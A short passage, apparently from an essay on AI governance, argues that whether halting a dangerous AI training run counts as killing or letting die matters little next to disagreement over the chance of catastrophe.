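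The earlier estimate of 150,000 falls in that range, so a state in that position could not justify its choice by citing the label. If the state had paid for the dangerous training run, not stopping it might also count as doing harm. The 150,000 would then count as 300,000, and the order would be justified under either label.

With a weight of two, the range in which the label matters is narrow compared with the disagreement about the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% differ by a factor of 20. Even if they agreed on whether a pause kills patients or lets them die, most opponents would still disagree about the pause almost as much as before.
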